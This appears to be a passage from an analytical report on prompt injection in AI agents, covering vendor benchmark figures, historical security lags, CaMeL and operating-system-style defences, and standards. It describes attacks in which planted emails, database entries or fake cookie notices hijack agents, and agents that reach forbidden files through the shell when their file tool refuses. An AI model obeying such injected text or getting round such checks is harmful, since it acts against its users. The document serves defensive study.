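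*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a firm commissioned by Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Code with Auto Mode in 72 scenarios, each run ten times, but that Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher, soon succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. He made too few attempts to give a reliable rate, but his successes show that zero was too optimistic.

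The security company PromptArmor has also built a test based on office work. In *FrontierBreach*, it claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says has withstood every other known test. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from finding them, but its claim fits what happened with earlier scores of zero.

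### Training on more attacks

The obvious response to a new attack is to add it to the model's training, as OpenAI has done with GPT-Red's attacks in every release since GPT-5.3. One attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its tests found no loss of ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

However, a larger collection of attacks does not always produce a better defence. In November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may repeat the same attack many times. This happens easily, particularly when people earn prizes for successful attacks and have found one that works. The second competition, for example, included 63 nearly identical attacks.

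A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick could learn to recognise the trick without learning to ignore strangers' instructions in general. This may be why Anthropic and OpenAI put so much work into automated attackers that change their methods. The number of attacks a company has collected is therefore a poor measure of how secure its agents are.

### Retired tests and uneven disclosure

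Tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting ART results with Claude Sonnet 5 because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Replacing the test was reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't show which is better. But each time a test is replaced, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, and the company whose models are being compared helps decide when to replace it.

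Attacks by outsiders on finished products are a useful check on such tests. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a programme that paid people to attack its latest model. Anthropic was still setting up the programme for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so customers had to judge the release without those results.

Anthropic discloses more about attacks on its models than OpenAI, its main competitor. Its system cards usually give attack success rates per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had one section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and services such as email. It had earlier noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not show how success rates rise when an attacker persists. Anthropic's fuller disclosure makes its weaknesses easier to find.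 A headline about its browser agent failing 31.5% of the time was possible only because Anthropic had published the figure.

OpenAI prefers to report robustness, the share of attacks that fail, and this measure also makes a similar result look better. It reported more than 97% robustness for GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of indirect attacks. Gray Swan measured a 3.1% success rate for a single attempt on the same model, which is equivalent to 96.9% robustness, almost the same score. But in Gray Swan's test, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time.

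OpenAI reported in October 2026 that a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). That is about one failure in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect ones. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that has a trustworthy owner but reads untrustworthy email.

Models can also rank differently when an attack runs over a conversation instead of a single message. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests by the network company Cisco on 15 models from five developers. These seem to have been direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the model. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with a single message to 24.7% over a conversation, and against Claude Opus 4.6 it rose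 from 3.6% to 16.2%. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate over a conversation from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that reasoning was off by default, so ordinary users got the more vulnerable version.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers follow its recommendation to add protection outside the model, but its request that developers publish results for persistent attackers is a good one. GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% and Opus 5's 2.0% can't be compared directly, because the first is the share of attacks that failed, the second is the share that succeeded within 15 attempts, and the attacks were different. Few buyers will know this, so a developer that spends more on resistance to prompt injection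 may find it hard to charge more for it.

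## How far the earlier cases apply to AI agents

The table below compares AI agents with the five earlier technologies. The web has two rows because its two flaws had different histories. Each row covers only the attack it names, and many of the dates are estimates.

| Case and attack | Wide adoption | First large-scale harm | Fix available | Fix reached most users | Complete fix known? | Who could impose it | What forced the change |
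|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones: blue boxes | Early 1950s | 1960s–1970s, modest losses | 1976 | Early 1980s | Yes, in principle since 1922 | Bell System | Electronic exchanges needed faster signalling |
| Windows: network worms | About 2000 | 2001 | 2001 | 2006–2007 | Yes, for most home PCs | Microsoft | Repeated worms |
| Web: SQL injection | About 2000 | 2004 | Early 1990s | 2010s | Yes | Nobody; toolmakers came closest | Libraries that write safe queries |
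| Web: unencrypted pages | About 2000 | Public by 2013 | About 1995 | 2017 | Yes | Browser makers | News of surveillance, free certificates, browser warnings |
| Smartphones: known flaws | About 2012 | 2025 (iPhone) | 2011 (iPhone), 2015 (Android) | About 2012 (iPhone), unclear (Android) | Yes, a prompt update | Apple; on Android, Google and each phone maker | Apple's own choice; on Android, the Stagefright flaws |
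| Household devices: factory passwords | About 2012 | 2016 | Before 2012 | Not yet; perhaps 2032 in Europe | Yes | Governments | Mirai, then new laws |
| AI agents: prompt injection | 2025–2026 | Small so far | Partial fixes only | Not yet | No | Model makers, but only for the model | Undecided |

The security lag was about six years for Windows worms, ten to fifteen for SQL injection, 17 for unencrypted web pages and about 30 for blue boxes. In each case, engineers already knew a good fix when the attacks began, so the delay came from getting companies to use it and replacing old equipment. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so the time needed to find one, if one exists, would add to the time needed to get it into use.

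A fix could spread quickly, though. The Bell System controlled its whole network and still took the longest of the earlier cases, because its exchanges were expensive machines built to last for decades. Most agents rely on a model that runs in the maker's data centre, so the maker can replace the model for all its users at once. In this respect agents are more like the iPhone than the telephone network.

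### Cases people remember

These cases are not a fair sample, because people write histories of Windows viruses and blue boxes when something has gone wrong. If 50 technologies had come into wide use since 1950 and their makers had secured 45 of them in time, a book about security failures would cover only the other five. The cases can therefore show how a long lag comes about, but not how often new technologies have one.

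The length of the lag depends as much on the choice of attack as on the choice of technology. A row for malicious smartphone applications would show no lag, because smartphones had sandboxes before most people owned one. If the telephone row covered attacks on SS7, the signalling system that operators still use, it would show a lag of more than thirty years that may not be over.

The table could also be biased in the other direction, because a product that fraud destroyed early on would never have reached wide adoption, and nobody would think to include it. The range of six to 30 years therefore describes a few well-known failures and is not a forecast for agents.

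### Newman's comparison with Windows 95

In Second Thoughts, Steve Newman compares the generality of AI agents to the open access of Windows 95, which let viruses spread but also gave developers a lot of freedom. Agents are similarly attractive because they can take on almost any task, using whatever they read along the way.

Newman's main reservation about his own comparison was that nobody knows how to build a secure version of AI "even in principle". In 1995, secure operating systems were "already a mature science", and Microsoft only had to move its customers to one. Newman knew of some good work on secure agents, but thought every technique either restricted what the agent could do or only made attacks take more work.

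If Newman is right, agents are in a worse position than Windows 95 was, because Microsoft was already selling its eventual replacement, Windows NT, when Windows 95 came out. The comparison still helps explain why companies release a general-purpose product before they can secure it, but it is little help in predicting when agents' security problems will be fixed.

Newman also thought that developers and attackers had both improved since 1995. Developers have decades of experience with viruses and spam, and can spot and block a new pattern of attack much faster. Attackers can use machine learning to reword an attack until it gets past the defences.

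### Whether prompt injection can be designed out

The fixes for blue boxes and SQL injection both separate commands from users' content, which works because the machine never has to interpret that content. A telephone exchange can connect a call without processing what the callers say, and a database can look up a name without interpreting it. An agent that summarises an email has to interpret the email, and it does so with the same model that decides what to do next.

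David C made a related argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. A database treats instructions and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, or mark the text that came from outside, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

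He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and says designers should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. He recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what its owner would let the stranger do. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

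This argument rests on how current models work, and David C doesn't claim to have proved that a fix is impossible. His warning about timing is easier to check against history. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, by which time databases were a core part of many websites but few of those sites had dealt with the risk. He fears that companies are repeating this pattern by building language models into most applications.

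Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's testers attacked the agent in its Atlas browser by putting a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI fixed the agent, but wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

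The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can repair its model. The objection has some merit, since OpenAI's post also advises users to stay logged out where possible, check each confirmation carefully and avoid broad instructions such as "take whatever action is needed". But even if the comparison is unfair to users, it could still be right about how hard prompt injection is to solve.

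The main reply to this pessimism is that David C's argument applies to today's models, and a different architecture could keep instructions and data apart. For example, the software around a model could mark every token that came from outside, in a form that an attacker can't type. In 2025 Egor Zverev and colleagues tried something like this in a design called ASIDE, which changes the numbers that represent a word when the word is data. Their models were better at separating instructions from data and resisted some standard injection tests more often. However, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) says that no solution of this kind is in wide use.

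Even if text could be perfectly marked as data, a model would still have to learn to respect the mark. A processor will refuse to run memory as code once it is marked as data. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask readers to imagine building a defence on a processor that kept this rule only with some probability. An attacker would look for the cases where the processor broke the rule.

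The other problem is that agents are often supposed to follow instructions they find. An agent can't use a tool, for example, without following instructions in its manual, which comes from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues also describe an agent asked to summarise a report of a software fault. The report may include a note that it depends on another report, and a helpful agent will read that one too. Whether this is good work or a successful attack depends on who wrote the text and how far the new task departs from the original one. This problem did not arise with SQL, because a visitor's phone number is never supposed to change a website's query.

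### CaMeL: limiting the damage

If a model will sometimes believe an attacker, the software around it can still limit what happens next. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. It works in five steps:

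1. A planning model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the address. This "quarantined" model has no tools.
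4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an email that a stranger could have written.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the label against a policy. If Bob's address is already on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the planning model never reads the instruction and the program has no step that forwards anything. The attacker could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison, who proposed the two-model design in 2023, had not noticed this flaw. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to fix it, and they work even if the attacker controls the quarantined model's output.

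The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, email, travel and office chat. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. In later tests by the builders of rival systems, CaMeL did equally well on security but completed far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) covers only the banking tasks. With its security policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack and succeeded in 18 of 48 attempts at ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the policies off.

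CaMeL probably reduces an agent's usefulness more than its designers' figures suggest, because two separate groups found a completion rate of 30 to 38%. These groups are rivals with a reason to show CaMeL at its worst, and they used different models and adapted code. CaMeL is also expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median task it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent.

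To find out where the protection comes from, Garby and colleagues paired 16 banking tasks with nine attacks each. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed an action that the program for the user's task would never contain. For example, an attacker can't steal money through an agent whose program only reads recent transactions. About two-thirds of the attacks should fail simply because the planning model writes the program before the agent reads any untrusted text.

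The one exception was a user task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, and two attacks succeeded this way with policies off.

Some attacks would get past any design like this. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill described in a text file, and an attacker has replaced the file, the agent will do exactly what the user asked and pay the attacker. Garby and colleagues report that several independent systems failed on the same few cases. False data can also do harm without containing any instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks using planted false data succeeded in 23.1% of tests against CaMeL, even with its policies on.

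CaMeL's labels also have gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if a customer's balance is below a certain amount. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if it changes, so an unchanged variable counts as public even though it reveals that the balance is not below that amount. In another case, an attacker could exploit the way CaMeL retries a failed program to learn one yes-or-no fact per attempt. Twenty such facts would reveal a balance of up to about a million dollars. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already named such indirect leaks as a weakness, along with CaMeL's complete trust in the user's first request.

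Programmers can repair leaks of this sort. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and checked its labelling rules with a mathematical proof. Their system completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both times through the replaced text file.

### CaMeL with several agents or a screen

Agents increasingly hand work to other agents, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't hold when they do. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and the third directed the other two. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague. An attacker had put an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

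The first two programs ran correctly, and neither planning model received the attacker's text. But the agent in charge pasted the summary into its order to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole order as a trusted request from its user, so its planning model received the attacker's instruction and added a step that emailed the data out. In a larger test, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. None succeeded with an extended version that sends orders and data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query keeps commands separate from data. The extended version completed fewer tasks, though only slightly fewer with the strongest models.

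Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write steps in advance for every likely situation, such as a cookie notice appearing. The plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was for situations that never came up. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test. An attacker still couldn't add a new step, but a fake cookie notice could make the agent follow a step already in the plan and click on a malicious advertisement.

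Both of these papers share an author with the original CaMeL paper, so they are not independent tests, but both report the design's weaknesses. The loss of usefulness also seems common to the whole approach. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose safe designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". Users may not accept this limit, since makers advertise agents that can do almost anything.

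### Agents as operating systems

An operating system has to run untrusted programs and stop them from damaging the machine or each other. Several research groups have asked whether its protections would also work for agents. Pirch and colleagues treat the language model as an untrusted user, the software around it as the core of the operating system, and its tools as the fixed set of requests that programs can make to that core. By this analogy, an agent should stay secure even if its model is tricked, as a good operating system does when a user is tricked.

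They think many of the old protections transfer. An agent can run in a sandbox, its network access can be limited to approved addresses, and each add-on can have only the permissions it needs. A weather tool, for example, doesn't need access to email. The rule that a processor must not run data as code transfers worst, because language models have no reliable equivalent.

To see what agents did in practice, researchers tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar programs in 2026. An attacker could send the agent messages or supply a malicious add-on. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials.

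| Agent | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security as the main goal | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | As little code as possible | 7 | 8 | 1 |

All four agents let one user extract another user's data, and all four sent messages to people they should not have contacted. Some of the failures were simple mistakes. For example, an OpenClaw security check missed a dangerous command if the programmer put the opening bracket on the next line. NemoClaw runs the same OpenClaw program inside a sandbox, which stopped attempts to steal credentials and overwrite the agent's code.

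The counts depend on the choice of attacks, and the programs change quickly. Pirch and colleagues used recommended settings where they could, and switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default. They ran the main test with an open model from Alibaba. When they repeated it on IronClaw with models from Google and OpenAI, some attacks needed rewording but most still worked, so a better model would not have solved most of these problems.

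In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied programming agents, which Pirch and colleagues had left out. They looked in agents for 116 mechanisms described in standard operating systems textbooks. Only 11 had carried over intact, and 65 were missing, most of which were protections. Another 26 were present, but their protection depended on the model following instructions or on a check that an attacker could get around. They judged 84 of the 116 by reading documents and designs, without an experiment or published measurement.

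Li and colleagues found such gaps in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. When the agent's file tool refused to write to a forbidden location, the agent could still write there through the command line, because the check was in the tool and not in the system. All three also reloaded saved sessions without checking whether somebody had altered them, so a forged entry in the saved file reached the model as a message from the user. The experiments tested whether each boundary held but did not measure how often an attacker would get past it.

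A written rule such as "never open files outside this folder" can't serve as a security boundary. A boundary has to check every attempt to cross it, be out of reach of whatever it controls, and be simple enough to verify. A rule in the model's instructions meets none of these requirements, because the model may ignore it, an attacker's text can contradict it, and nobody can prove what the model will do.

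Christodorescu and colleagues are less optimistic about borrowing from operating systems. A phone application has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. If a user asks it to comment on one fault report, it needs permission to write in one box on one page, and its next task may need quite different permissions. A person or program has to work out the right permissions each time, possibly after the agent has read an attacker's text. Useful rules about clicks are also hard to write, because a click can log a user in or delete a file.

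These difficulties are real, but they don't excuse most of the flaws the two 2026 papers found. Engineers have known for decades how to keep one user's data from other users and how to protect a log from the program it records. Newman's reservation applies much less to the software around the model than to the model itself, and in that software agents resemble Windows 95. This is good evidence for the weak claim that early products lack protections their makers could have included. The race for customers that Anderson describes may not be the whole reason, though, because OpenClaw began as one programmer's free project.

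### What could shorten or lengthen the lag

Central updates are the best reason to expect a shorter lag. OpenAI used an automated attacker to find the attack that prompted its December 2025 update, trained a new version of the Atlas agent to resist such attacks, and gave it to every Atlas user. The automated attacker can test an attack in a simulator and read the target's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In the best case, the fix reaches users before any criminal finds the flaw. However, OpenAI was describing its own product and gave no figures for how much harder the new version was to attack.

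Early attention from researchers should also help. Researchers were testing agents within a day of their release, whereas computer viruses spread for years before many specialists studied them. AI can also search the ordinary code around a model for flaws, which should help makers find mistakes like OpenClaw's faulty check. Attackers can use AI the same way, and anyone can read the code of an open-source program.

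Growing permissions increase the harm a successful attack can do, which can outweigh improvements in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model halves the chance that an attack succeeds, but the agent can now make payments, so a typical success costs the victim $500 instead of $100. The expected loss per attack is then two and a half times as high.

People are also publishing add-ons faster than anyone can check them. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offered more than a million skills for OpenClaw and similar agents by May 2026, and that the scanning service VirusTotal had found hundreds of malicious skills in February. Skills are hard to review because the model decides which tools to use only when it follows a skill, so the same text can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another.

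Automated attackers make test results go out of date faster. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, with a filter that looks for prompt injection. The filter stopped every attack from a fixed list, but a program that generated new attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and in 13.2% of those involving a bank account.

These forces will probably affect users differently. Someone who uses a large company's agent with few added tools may get protection against each newly discovered attack within weeks. Someone who runs a free AI agent at home with skills from 20 strangers depends on all of them for security, much as the owner of a cheap camera depends on others.

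### Whether model makers will solve the problem themselves

Some people in the security industry expect the model makers to deal with prompt injection themselves. A few companies make the leading models, they all want to solve the problem, and they release a new model every six to twelve months. One release can make a whole group of attacks useless. On this view, companies that sell separate filters will lose out, because each new model leaves less for a filter to catch while the filter keeps raising false alarms.

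The results in *AutoDojo* support the point about filters. Without any filter, fewer than 10% of the fixed attacks worked on DeepSeek's model. Adding a filter stopped these attacks but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, which few customers would accept. Anthropic's filters have done much better, but Anthropic also makes the model.

The objection is that even if attacks succeed less and less often, there may never be a guarantee against them. Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker can keep looking for the other 1%. Nobody would accept a parameterised query that failed once in a hundred times. The model makers don't offer a guarantee, as OpenAI's statement shows.

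Model makers also control only part of the system. When Pirch and colleagues ran IronClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, their attempt to extract another user's data failed within the budget they had set, but the software still had no barrier between users. A better model also can't detect a false payment file if the attacker has made it believable. People who expect the model makers to succeed generally accept this last point, and think false information from trusted sources will be the lasting problem. Model makers will probably make crude injections rare, but they are much less likely to make it safe to give an agent unlimited permissions.

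### Official standards

The European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 223, which sets basic security requirements for AI models and systems in general, not just agents. David C uses it to recommend that organisations train their developers, limit an agent's actions with ordinary software, and keep detailed records. An attacker usually needs several tries, so a run of failed tool calls in those records can be an early warning.

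In August 2025, the US standards agency NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for evidence on how to secure agents, and in February it announced a programme to develop standards for them. NIST's standards are voluntary for most companies. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and probably covers agent programs that people install, but its design rules don't apply until December 2027.

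Regulators will find it harder to write rules for agents than for cameras. Britain could ban universal default passwords in one sentence because everyone knew what manufacturers should do instead. Manufacturers couldn't obey a law that banned prompt injection. A workable standard could require separate permissions for each tool, logs that the agent can't alter, and tests against persistent attackers. Manufacturers already know how to do all three, and customers could compare the results.
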